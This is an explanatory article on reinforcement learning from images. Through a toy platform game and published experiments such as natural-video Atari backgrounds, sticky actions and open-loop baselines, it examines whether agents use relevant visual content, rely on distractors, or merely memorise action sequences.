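# Visual distractors and generalisation in reinforcement learning: do agents perceive or memorise?

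## Three ways an agent can score well from images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, usually a game or a physics simulator. Many agents work from images. At every step, a neural network takes in a picture of the screen, or a short stack of recent pictures, and outputs an action. Such agents have reached record scores on Atari video games and have learned to make simulated bodies run and hop. A high score alone does not show what the network has learned. Its actions may depend on the parts of the picture that matter, depend on irrelevant parts that happened to coincide with success in training, or follow a sequence that needs no picture.

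In a toy game that illustrates the difference, an avatar starts at the left of a level and can move right or jump. After four steps to the right, it stands just short of a pit, which it can clear only by jumping from that spot on the fifth step. The level is the same every time, and clouds in the background slide left as the avatar advances, as scenery does in many side-scrolling games.

Suppose three agents have learned this game. Agent A moves right four times and jumps on the fifth step, whatever the screen shows. Agent B jumps when a certain cloud reaches a certain place on the screen. Agent C jumps when the pit's edge is near. On the training level all three jump at the same instant from the same spot, so we couldn't distinguish them by their scores or by recordings of their play.

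The latent state is the set of facts that determine rewards and what happens next, which in this game are the positions of the avatar and the pit. The observation is what the agent receives, here an image that shows the latent state and some clouds. The reward might be 1 for landing on the far side and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the game), usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected return. The return depends on the agent's actions, not on which part of the image, if any, led to them.

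The actions of agents B and C depend on what they currently observe, so their policies are closed-loop, while agent A's is open-loop. The cloud is a distractor because it changes without affecting rewards or the game's dynamics. For agent B it is also a spurious feature, because it correlates with the right action in training but has no causal effect on the task. Here, an agent perceives if its actions change when task-relevant content changes and stay the same when only distractors change, which is true only of agent C.

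### One simulator for training and testing

For years, the standard benchmarks gave researchers little chance to notice the difference. The two dominant suites were a collection of Atari 2600 games and a set of simulated bodies that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that both suites evaluate a policy on exactly the environment in which it trained. Supervised learning, by contrast, normally keeps test data separate from training data.

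Researchers had reasons to train and test agents in the same simulator. Classical reinforcement learning asked whether an agent could find a good policy in one environment at all, and "generalisation" meant coping with states of that environment that the agent had not yet visited. The field treated changing the simulator between training and evaluation as a different problem, transfer learning, according to *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018), which put natural video behind these tasks. Shared simulators also made results easy to replicate and compare.

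But the Atari games were deterministic. A sequence of moves that worked once would work every time, so agent A would score as well as agent C when tested in the same simulator. Kirk and colleagues cite several results in which trained policies did badly on slightly changed versions of their environments, or failed when only the random seed that set the starting conditions was new.

### The formal setting and the generalisation gap

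Testing whether appearance alone disrupts a policy requires an environment whose look can change while everything else stays fixed. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup clearly. The benchmark is a side-scrolling platform game in which standard image-based agents still fail after changes of colour or lighting alone. Its formal description starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that receives an observation instead of the latent state. The process consists of latent states s, actions a, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of the next state, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

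To this they add a visual configuration ξ, which fixes the background, the colours, the lighting and so on. It enters in one place only: the drawing rule O_ξ(o | s), the probability of image o when the latent state is s. Neither P nor r contains ξ, so two configurations are two pictures of one game. The expected return of a policy π under configuration ξ, over an episode of T steps, is

J(π; ξ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(T−1) r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) ].

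Let the configurations come from one distribution, D_train, while the agent learns and from another, D_eval, afterwards. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two average returns:

Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_eval).

When a brick wall replaces the clouds in the pit game, agent B's undiscounted return drops from 1 to 0, a gap of 1. Agents A and C both have a gap of 0.

A short theorem in *KAGE-Bench* makes clear what the gap measures. For a policy that reacts only to the current image, the drawing rule and the policy combine into a single rule from latent states to actions,

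π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s),

where the sum runs over all possible images. The return under configuration ξ equals the return of this combined rule in the underlying game. A new look can therefore cost reward only by changing what the agent does in the same latent state. Agent A ignores o altogether, so no redrawing of the game can open a gap for it.

A gap of zero is therefore weak evidence on its own. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have one too, and Cherepanov and colleagues add that so can an agent that fails both before and after the change. Both groups want performance itself reported alongside the gap.

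Moving the pit falls outside this definition because it changes the latent state, not just the drawing. Kirk and colleagues use a broader model that covers it, the contextual Markov decision process. A context, such as the seed that generates a level, stays fixed within an episode and may affect the starting state, dynamics and rewards as well as the picture. The gap is defined in the same way, as expected return on the training contexts minus expected return on the test contexts.

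### Four changes to the pit game

| Change | Agent A (fifth step) | Agent B (cloud) | Agent C (pit's edge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the background | clears the pit | fails | clears the pit |
| Move the pit | fails | fails | clears the pit |
| Blank the picture | clears the pit | fails | fails |
| Delay the agent on its way | fails | clears the pit | clears the pit |

A high score on the blank-screen test is a warning sign, because the agent earned it without a picture. Agent C fails this test, as it should, because its jump depends on seeing the edge. In the delay test, the avatar is held in place for two steps. Agent A keeps counting during the pause, so it jumps two steps' distance too early and falls into the pit. Agent B survives because its cloud moves only when the avatar does. If the cloud had drifted with the wind, it would have kept moving during the pause, and agent B would have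 fallen in too.

Swapping the background makes only agent B fail. A and C are unaffected, so an agent can do well on a distractor test without ever using the picture. A second test is needed to tell A from C, such as blanking the picture or adding a delay. Moving the pit also separates them, but A and B both fail, so the result doesn't show which fault an agent has.

### Clouds and clocks in real games

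Agents trained on Sonic the Hedgehog can closely resemble Agent B. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game, rewarding them for moving right, and made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. The maps highlighted clouds, background textures and the timer in the corner. An agent trained on the scoreboard alone still reached the same training reward of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the mean reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains are modest, but they are consistent with the scoreboard having served as a shortcut.

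Song and colleagues model an observation as o = h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the latent state and θ is the identity of the level. The function f draws what stays the same in every level, g_θ draws the scenery and is the only part that depends on θ, and h combines the two. Because the scenery also depends on s, the cloud accurately indicates where the avatar is as long as the level stays the same, so an agent can use it as a shortcut. A film that runs behind the game regardless of what happens in it may clutter the image badly, but an agent cannot use it in place of the pit's edge.

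With a single training level, the reward does not favour f over g. Song and colleagues show this for the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic cost. A policy can put a share α of its weight on the f part and 1 − α on the g part. Every value of α does equally well in training, but only α = 1 is best across levels. For a one-step version, they prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the weight on g.

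Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) also built a real Agent A for *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a deterministic version of the Atari game Pong that ends at the first point, and added a progress bar that counts frames and synthetic images beside the playing field as distractions. One agent saw only the progress bar. On a scale where 0 is the best attainable play and 1 the worst, its shortfall after training was 0.023, so it won at Pong without seeing the ball. Its shortfall stayed at 0.023 with new distractions, because it could not see them. But it rose to 0.954 when the game started with a random number of idle moves during which the bar stood still. An agent that saw only the playing field stayed below 0.01 on both tests.

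The agent that saw the whole image, including the ball, the bar and the distractions, played almost perfectly in training but failed both tests, with shortfalls of 0.655 after the delayed start and 0.699 with new distractions. It had a full view of the ball but had not learned to rely on it. Real networks can apparently mix the habits that the pit game keeps separate.

A failure on a background swap is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. One of the Pong agents saw the field and the distractions but no bar, and its performance fell by 0.642 when the distractions changed. When Hüyük and colleagues froze its image-processing layers and retrained only the layers that choose actions, it recovered nearly all of the loss. The frozen layers still provided the information the agent needed, but the action layers had treated a familiar situation as a new one because its surroundings had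 changed. An agent of type C might fail at the brick wall for the same reason, even if it never used the cloud as a cue.

### Why a timed sequence needs a clock

Many image-based agents have no memory. Cherepanov and colleagues give their standard agent a single frame, and Atari agents conventionally receive the last four, which are enough to show which way a ball is moving but not how long the game has run. If such a network receives the same blank image at every step, its distribution of actions never changes, so it cannot schedule four moves to the right and then a jump. It can still repeat the same action throughout, which sometimes works. In *KAGE-Bench*, a policy that presses right and jump together at every step succeeds in 59% of episodes, though its return is far below that of trained agents, partly because the reward function penalises each jump.

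A network without memory can follow a timed sequence only if something in the picture changes with time, such as a timer, a progress bar, scrolling scenery or the avatar's position. Agent A in the table must therefore have a memory or be a script. A memoryless version that relied on an on-screen clock would play identically in training but fail when the screen went blank, much as agent B does. Its policy would technically be closed-loop, with the clock as a spurious feature, but it would still have learned a fixed series of moves. A delay exposes both versions, unless the clock stops and starts with the avatar.

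Such clocks arise without anybody planting them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) attributes them to the agent's own policy. Once the agent settles on one route, elapsed time, posture, location and past moves are correlated along it, and any of them can stand in for the facts that matter. The paper calls this policy confounding. In one of its mazes, a green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows which of two goals holds the reward. The trained agent goes up on green and down on purple. From then on its location is enough to pick the right goal, so the network can stop remembering the signal. Suau and colleagues then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from the current policy's play, could no longer choose the correct goal. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from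 stored play by earlier policies, still could if the store was large. That contrast supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic tasks.

They also distinguish this failure from failure in a new environment. The ice pushed the agent onto paths that were possible, and even likely, in the original maze. The delay in the pit game is the same kind of test, because the pit and the scenery are unchanged and the avatar only arrives late.

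### Two senses of memorising

Agent A's flaw is trajectory memorisation, which means it scores by repeating a sequence of actions that worked in training. Training-set memorisation, by contrast, arises when there are several levels to learn. The agent responds correctly to each level it has met but has not learned a rule that carries over to new levels.

The published task closest to the pit game, the jumping task in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018), shows the second fault. A grey rectangle must jump over a white obstacle, and the jump succeeds from exactly one distance. Varying the floor height and obstacle position yields 1,271 tasks. Agents trained on 6 of them solved all 6, but solved 36 of the other 1,265, or 2.8%. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a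 later version with 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which give 286 tasks. The floor height is visible but does not affect when to jump.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe two rules that would both solve the training tasks. Under the first, the agent jumps when its distance from the obstacle reaches the right value. Under the second, it uses the obstacle's position to identify the task, then looks up where on the screen the jump worked in that task. The second rule uses the relevant part of the picture at every step. Like agent C, an agent that followed it in the pit game could still succeed after a background swap and a delay, and would fail on a blank screen. Only a pit in a place that no training level had used would distinguish the two agents.

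## Natural video behind Atari and MuJoCo: the 2018 experiment

A background swap and a blank screen are enough to tell the three pit-game agents apart. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues ran versions of both tests on the field's standard benchmarks. They put footage of cars driving behind Atari games and simulated bodies, and in some runs they replaced the whole picture with random noise. Because they made these changes from the start of training, their results show how well an agent can learn from a given kind of picture, but give little evidence of how a trained agent copes when the picture changes.

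### The case for natural images

Zhang and colleagues judged the complexity of a benchmark by the length of the program that produces it. Some Atari games have less than 100 kilobytes of source code, and MuJoCo's core physics engine takes up about one megabyte, while a single stereo camera on a robot generates more than ten megabytes per second. They argued that agents developed in such simple environments often learn brittle policies that fail outside them.

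Random noise also makes a picture harder to describe, and it is easier to add than film. The researchers preferred real footage because they thought it made the task more meaningful, and because it comes in collections that can be split into training and test sets. They also wanted tasks that anyone with a computer and an internet connection could replicate, which ruled out robots.

Another complaint was that existing benchmarks mix the difficulty of seeing with the difficulty of acting. An agent that plays an Atari game from images has to both recognise what is on the screen and find a good policy, and its final score does not show which held it back. Two of the paper's three task families isolate the visual part by having an agent move around a photograph to classify it or find an object in it. The third keeps the familiar games and changes their backgrounds.

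### How the film got behind the game

In many Atari games, bright figures move over a black screen. Zhang and colleagues replaced every exactly black pixel with the matching pixel of a video frame, which left the figures on top. They used 840 videos of driving cars from Kinetics, a public collection of clips of human actions. They picked videos at random and played the frames in order, so the background moved smoothly. The video ran independently of the game, so unlike the clouds in Sonic, it offered the agent no shortcut.

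MuJoCo agents normally receive joint positions and velocities as numbers, so there is no image to add video to. In PixelMuJoCo, the version used here, they instead received images from a camera that followed the body, and natural video replaced the floor. The four bodies were Hopper (a single leg), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Ant (four legs) and Swimmer (a jointed chain).

Every agent received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. The network had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one fully connected layer. It had no memory beyond the four frames. On 16 Atari games, Zhang and colleagues compared DQN, which estimates the value of each action, with PPO, A2C and ACKTR, which adjust the policy directly and differ in how they compute and limit each update. They ran five random seeds and used the same training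 settings for all the Atari and MuJoCo tasks.

### Pure noise in place of the MuJoCo picture

The MuJoCo agents learned about as well with the film as without it, with small gaps in HalfCheetah and Hopper. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training had settled in a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small adjustment improves even if much better ones exist, and that this policy ignored the picture. If so, the similar scores don't show that the agents had learned to look past the traffic.

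To check, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on pure Gaussian noise, with every pixel redrawn at random at each step. PPO and A2C learned policies as good as those learned from the real picture. The researchers concluded that current algorithms solve the MuJoCo tasks open-loop. They left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended substituting noise as a general test for open-loop policies.

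That conclusion contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the agents trained on pictures ignored them. The second is that the tasks can be solved without a picture, which would make PixelMuJoCo "an odd choice for an RL benchmark". The first could be true even if the second is false, because an agent stuck in a local optimum may ignore a picture that would have helped it.

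### What a network can do with noise

An agent that trains on noise has no choice but to be open-loop. Under pure noise, the image o has the same distribution N(o) in every latent state s, so the previous section's combined rule from latent states to actions becomes

π_noise(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) N(o) = p(a).

At every step of every episode, the agent draws its action from the same distribution p(a), regardless of the latent state. Successive observations share some of their four frames, so actions close together in time can be correlated, but actions four or more steps apart are independent. As with a blank screen, the network can't track time, so it can't swing a leg back and forth in a steady rhythm. In MuJoCo, where an action is a set of torques, the most it can do is push each joint with a constant average force plus random variation.

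These agents therefore did not learn a memorised trajectory. Memorisation would otherwise be plausible in MuJoCo, because the standard tasks are deterministic apart from a small random change to the starting state (*Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, 2021).

It is hard to believe that a constant push gets the most out of these tasks. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, measured how far a policy can get if it ignores its observations but does have a clock. They moved each joint towards a position that followed a sine wave,

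q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where the phase θ advances with time and a search procedure sets the amplitude a, the phase shift φ, the offset b and the speed of the wave. They compared these oscillators with ordinary agents that trained for a million steps on joint positions and velocities. SAC, in the last column, is an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

| Mean return in Raffin and colleagues | PPO | Oscillators | SAC |
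|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 334 | 356 | 240 |
| Hopper | 1,817 | 1,241 | 4,039 |
| Ant | 796 | 1,235 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,770 | 2,400 | 10,538 |

Swimmer fits the claim that the task needs no observation, since oscillators with a fixed rhythm do better there than either learning algorithm. On the other three bodies, the oscillators score in the same range as PPO, but SAC earns roughly three to four times as much. Comparing them only with PPO would suggest that observations hardly matter in these tasks, even though an agent that uses observations better can earn much more reward.

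Unlike a network fed with noise, the oscillators also had the advantage of a clock and a simple controller that reads the joint angles to turn the desired positions into torques. Raffin and colleagues count that controller as part of the environment. Timing was essential even in Swimmer, where the return fell from 356 to −82 when all the joints moved in step. A network without a clock cannot keep two joints out of step, so a good Swimmer score from pure noise would be surprising.

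### Equal scores because neither agent learned

Two agents can have equal scores because both do well or because both do badly. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compares six algorithms that learn from images on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection built on MuJoCo, where the maximum score is 1,000. On the task of making a humanoid run, all six score 0 or 1, and they would presumably have scored the same if they had received noise instead of images. Yet observations clearly help in this task, because in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which introduced the collection, an algorithm called D4PG scored 643 on it from joint data.

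PPO, one of the two algorithms in the pure-noise result, often learns poorly from images in this kind of task. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), PPO scored 0 on hopping with a one-legged body, 4 on standing with it and 95 on running with the cheetah, after a million steps. Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned model that predicts what will happen next, scored 227, 903 and 836 from the same kind of input. In the 2026 comparison, PPO scored 0 and 1 on the two hopper tasks, while the best method scored 330 and 937.

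These numbers show that agents can learn to control bodies similar to PixelMuJoCo's from images, and that PPO often fails to. They can't be used to predict what a better algorithm would have scored in PixelMuJoCo, because the Control Suite has its own bodies and reward functions. Other algorithms could already learn control from images in 2018. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, D4PG scored 986 from images and 985 from joint data, but on hopping it scored only 250 from images and 613 from joint data.

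Zhang and colleagues also supported their reading with an earlier result, in which an algorithm called DDPG did about as well from images as from joint data. That result could equally support the opposite view, since an agent that reads the joints accurately from the image should also match one that receives them as numbers. The original paper, *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), reports equally fast learning only for "some simpler tasks". It also reports that some of the policies beat those of a planning method, even when DDPG learned from images, which would be surprising if the policies ignored their input.

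Training may also leave an agent blind to what is on the screen. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), including Zhang, trained agents on six Control Suite tasks with video playing in the background. The network learns what to extract from the image partly through its critic, the component that estimates future reward. Those estimates are poor early in training, and Tomar and colleagues argue that distractors make the resulting signal extremely noisy. Training the network to predict the next reward as well gave it a more reliable signal. A version trained to predict its own next internal state but not the reward collapsed, giving every image the same internal code. Like an agent that receives noise, it gets no useful information from the image, but the cause is its training rather than the task.

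Zhang's later work also uses physics tasks to test vision. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), of which she is first author, puts videos from the Kinetics dataset behind Control Suite tasks. Several methods that learn well on the plain background do much worse with the videos, where the paper's new method does substantially better. If the image made no difference to these tasks, methods that process it differently should not perform so differently.

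This evidence makes the claim about the tasks doubtful, except perhaps for Swimmer. The claim about the policies is more plausible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly, by comparing the scores of separately trained agents. A direct test would be to feed noise to an agent that had learned from the real picture and check whether its actions changed.

The noise test can mislead in the other direction too. If agents trained on noise fail while agents trained on the picture succeed, the picture was needed for learning, but the finished policy might still run without it. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes such a case in a physical experiment on controlling the drag of a flow. Measurements of the flow greatly helped an agent discover a policy that maximised drag. Replaying its recorded actions without observations, under matched and stable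 conditions, gave about the same average performance.

### Atari with a plain, a noisy and a filmed background

Natural video caused much larger losses in many of the 16 Atari games than in MuJoCo. The effect ranged from a small drop in some games to complete failure in others. Zhang and colleagues thought the agents with small drops might again be playing open-loop, though they report the pure-noise test only for MuJoCo.

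Replacing a black background with video could cause a large drop in performance for several reasons. The background now changes, so the same position in the game almost never produces the same image twice. It also contains edges, shapes and smooth movement that may resemble the game's own figures. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues ran some games with Gaussian noise in the background only, leaving the figures visible. Noise changes unpredictably from frame to frame, as video does for an agent that doesn't know it, but noise contains no objects. If noise reduces performance as much as video does, there is no reason to attribute the drop to anything specific to natural images.

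They found that, overall, agents in the four games in the main text did best on the plain background and worst with film, while noise ranged from harmless to damaging. Amidar and Beamrider show why the noise control was needed, because their results would have looked the same without it. In Amidar, where the player moves along the lines of a grid, PPO and ACKTR scored almost as well with background noise as on the plain screen, but collapsed with film. A constantly changing background was not much of a problem there, so the loss must come from something that film has and noise lacks. In Beamrider, a space shooter, no algorithm found a good policy with either background. Since noise alone was enough to prevent learning, Beamrider offers no evidence that natural images are especially hard.

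Noise can be easier for the agent than natural video partly because the network's first layer can average it out. The filters in that layer cover 8 by 8 pixels, and the average of 64 independent random values varies only one-eighth as much as a single value, so a filter that responds to a large enough figure can largely cancel the noise around it. Neighbouring pixels in a film tend to have similar values, so averaging removes much less, and the outline of a car may set off the same filter as a spaceship. Averaging would help less with figures only a few pixels wide, which might be why noise was so harmful in Beamrider, but the experiment did not test that.

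The comparison does not show whether the shapes in the film or their smooth motion hurt performance in Amidar, because noise has neither. *StarWM* (2026), a study of learned predictive models for control, adds the missing condition. In one setting, it plays a clip in order behind a Control Suite task, and in another, it shows a random frame from the same clip at every step. The second setting keeps the visual clutter but removes the continuity, so an agent cannot filter out the background by predicting how it will move.

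Zhang and colleagues inferred from the Atari results that a policy in these games cannot simply ignore the screen and "instead learns to parse the observation". The first claim is reasonable for the games where scores fell sharply with video backgrounds. If the agents trained on the plain background had ignored the screen, the same policy would have been available to the agents trained with video and would have scored as well. But an agent can use the screen without parsing the game. A version of agent A that reads a clock off the screen does this, and video could disrupt it too.

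### Shared videos, selected games and two code bases

Zhang and colleagues used natural data partly to separate training from testing, but they drew the videos for both from the same set of 840, so the experiment did not measure how agents perform with unseen videos. Sharing the videos should only have made the evaluation easier, so it does not explain the failures. Where performance dropped only slightly, the result is less reliable, because the agent might have become used to these particular videos. Later studies usually reserve some videos for testing. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) evaluates agents on 30 unseen videos, and *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) trains agents on 100 Kinetics clips of driving and tests them on others from the same category.

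The choice of games also limits the result. Zhang and colleagues mainly chose games with black backgrounds because the filter for black pixels works best there. Many of the games they illustrate, such as Space Invaders, Phoenix and Demon Attack, are shooters with small figures on an empty screen. The experiment includes few games with detailed scenery, where an agent may already have had to learn what to ignore.

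The background video may also hide part of the game. A projectile one or two pixels wide can disappear against a bright road, and a greyscale image has no colour to help tell them apart. Some of the lost reward could therefore be out of reach for any player, and the experiment did not measure how much of each game remained visible. Greyscale images did not necessarily make the task harder overall. *Contrastive World Models* (2026), which still uses Kinetics video as a test, keeps the background in colour and suggests that this could be more challenging.

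The algorithms were unstable. Zhang and colleagues ran them in two public implementations, OpenAI Baselines and one by Ilya Kostrikov, and performance differed greatly between the two. Using Baselines with its default settings, they could reproduce its published scores for only some of the games. Such differences are probably too small to explain a collapse like the one in Amidar. They cast more doubt on the claim that noise is as good as a picture, because that claim depends on finding no difference between learning curves from five seeds.

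Checking that claim takes more work than repeating the Atari runs, because the code that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019 contains only the Atari environments, with options for noise and video backgrounds. Others have since built on that code, including *R3L* (2024), which used it to put solid colours behind Breakout, Boxing and Pong.

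## Tests that remove the picture or break the action sequence

The pure-noise runs of 2018 tested whether an agent could learn a task without a picture. They could not detect whether an agent that learned from a real picture had ended up repeating a fixed series of moves. Researchers who suspected this kind of memorisation in Atari games had proposed a test for it in 2017.

### The Brute

The Atari games were deterministic because the console had no source of randomness and the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running its games in research, started each game in the same state every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how far an algorithm called the Brute could get by exploiting this determinism.

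The Brute builds a tree of everything it has tried. Each node is the history of every action taken and every screen received since the start of the game. The algorithm works back from the ends of the branches to find the best total reward reachable from each node. It then follows the best branch found so far, occasionally taking a random action in case there is a better one.

The Brute uses screens only as labels in this tree, so it cannot recognise a spaceship or treat two similar screens alike. In a deterministic game, the actions already determine the screens, so the labels add no information and the Brute memorises a list of moves.

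A high Atari score was no evidence that an agent used the screen, because the Brute could score well without it. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, while DQN averaged 3,501. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 and DQN 673. DQN clearly beat the Brute in the other three games that Machado and colleagues tried. An earlier study, which used a different evaluation procedure, found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

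### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed fixing this with what they called sticky actions. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the environment repeats the last action it executed instead of taking the agent's new one.

Suppose a memorised sequence changes action at every step. The probability that ten actions all take effect on time is 0.75^10, or about 6%. For a hundred actions it is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10^13, so an agent will almost never play a long sequence exactly as it learned it.

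Each disturbance is small, though. The probability that an action starts k frames late is 0.75 × 0.25^k, which gives an average delay of a third of a frame. Many agents choose an action only once every four frames, and the environment draws again at random on each of those frames until the action takes effect. The chosen action is lost completely only if the previous action repeats on all four frames, which has a probability of 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. An agent that responds to the screen can usually correct for errors of this size.

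| Mean score in Machado and colleagues | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%. A simpler learning method with hand-designed image features lost up to 19%.

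These numbers come from agents that were both trained and scored with sticky actions. They show that DQN can learn a policy that copes with unreliable controls, but not that the DQN agents trained on the deterministic games had learned one, because nobody tested those agents with sticky actions. The Brute's collapse also exaggerates how much sticky actions hurt open-loop play in general. Every random repeat creates a new branch in its tree, so it rarely visits the same history twice and can hardly learn anything. A search for the fixed list of moves with the best average score under sticky actions might have done better.

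In an older experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, agents that had evolved in deterministic games did much worse when the experimenters added mild randomness after training. Agents that had trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were less affected by the added randomness.

Sticky actions soon became a default setting in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning experiments. They usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still outperformed the original.

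### Why random waiting is a weaker test

Before sticky actions, researchers often varied only the start of the game. In a no-op start, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and k, then plays normally. This can expose an agent that trained from a single start, like the Pong agent that saw only a progress bar. But if training includes the random waits, there are only k + 1 openings to memorise, and the game is still deterministic after the wait. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the wait has no effect.

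Another option is to start agents from positions that human players have reached. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* to check the robustness of their agents. These starts are more varied, but the rest of the game again runs deterministically. Scores also become harder to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win all 21 points.

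Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones maintains uncertainty throughout the episode, but it can make an agent fail even when it plays well. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop over the edge loses a life. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by switching to "do nothing" before it lands at the edge.

### Scores from controllers without observations

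A more direct test of whether a task needs observations is to build the best possible controller that receives none. If a trained agent scores no higher than this open-loop baseline, its score is no evidence that it uses its input. Raffin and colleagues proposed their oscillators as such a baseline for simulated walking and swimming. The oscillators have about a dozen adjustable numbers. Finding good values for the HalfCheetah task took two minutes on an ordinary processor, while training SAC took 80 minutes.

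Beating the baseline is weaker evidence than it might appear, because a better search can raise the baseline. When Raffin and colleagues tripled the search budget, the oscillators' scores rose by roughly 70%, to 2,130 on Ant, 4,003 on HalfCheetah and 2,056 on Hopper. The Hopper score went from below PPO's reported mean to above it. (The paper lists the same PPO mean and error for Hopper and Walker, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake.) SAC's HalfCheetah score was still more than double the oscillators' score, so it is hard to attribute to a fixed rhythm.

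Raffin and colleagues also disturbed one of their trained agents' sensors by adding noise or making it output only zeros or a constant large value. SAC's performance dropped quickly, while the oscillators were unaffected because they don't read sensors. When SAC trained with noise on that sensor, it learned to do without it and largely avoided the drop. The task had never required the sensor, but the original agent had come to depend on it. An agent can come to depend on images in the same way, so its failure when the screen goes blank doesn't show that the task needs a picture.

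Pushing the simulated bodies at random moments instead hurt the oscillators, which can't detect a loss of balance. Raffin and colleagues accept that an open-loop controller can't recover from a fall. The oscillators still walked at 0.36 metres per second on a real four-legged robot, compared with 0.55 in simulation. SAC's speed dropped from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot. Raffin and colleagues blame the jerky commands SAC had learned, which worked in the simulator but not on the real motors, so this failure is weak evidence about whether observations are useful.

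### Replaying recorded actions

A researcher can record an agent's actions in one episode and replay them in another, which produces an open-loop controller without having to search for one. If the score stays the same, the agent didn't need to adjust its actions along the way.

The replay test works only if episodes differ. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, replaying an agent's actions reproduces its score even if the agent watched the screen at every step, so agents A and C from the pit game would both pass.

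The drag experiment in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* avoids this problem because it uses real water. An agent rotates a cylinder in a flow to increase or reduce its drag. The flow is chaotic and never starts in exactly the same state, even though the researchers let it settle for a minute before each episode. They replayed each recording five times.

| Average change in drag | Agent with flow measurements | Replay of its actions | Agent trained without flow measurements |
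|---|---|---|---|
| Task: increase drag | +25.5% | +23.2% | +1.8% |
| Task: reduce drag | −32.4% | −32.1% | −31.4% |

When the task was to increase drag, none of the ten agents that trained without flow measurements succeeded, although they still received the drag itself and readings from the motor.

The researchers attribute the difference between the two tasks to how the water responds. In about 94% of the recorded trajectories, the agent's actions reduced drag at first, including in most cases where drag later rose and stayed high. An agent rewarded for reducing drag therefore gets better rewards straight away, while one rewarded for increasing it must first get through a period of worse rewards, which the flow measurements apparently helped it do.

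A successful replay doesn't prove that the agent ignored its observations. The agent may have used them to choose each action and still produced a sequence that works without them.

### Unfamiliar starting states

A fixed sequence of actions should also fail if the game starts in an unusual position. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Amidar, a game in which the player walks along a grid of line segments, earns points for each new segment and avoids five enemies. They rebuilt the game to let them change its latent state directly.

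Some starting positions were ones the agent could have reached but normally didn't. These came from human games, the play of other trained agents, or the agent's own play followed by 10 or 20 random actions. Other positions were legal but impossible to reach in the original game, such as those with one to four segments already filled in, the player moved to a random place, or an enemy shifted along its path.

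The agents were a strong version of DQN that received the last four frames. They did badly in the unfamiliar positions, and worst after the researchers filled in segments or moved the player. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level.

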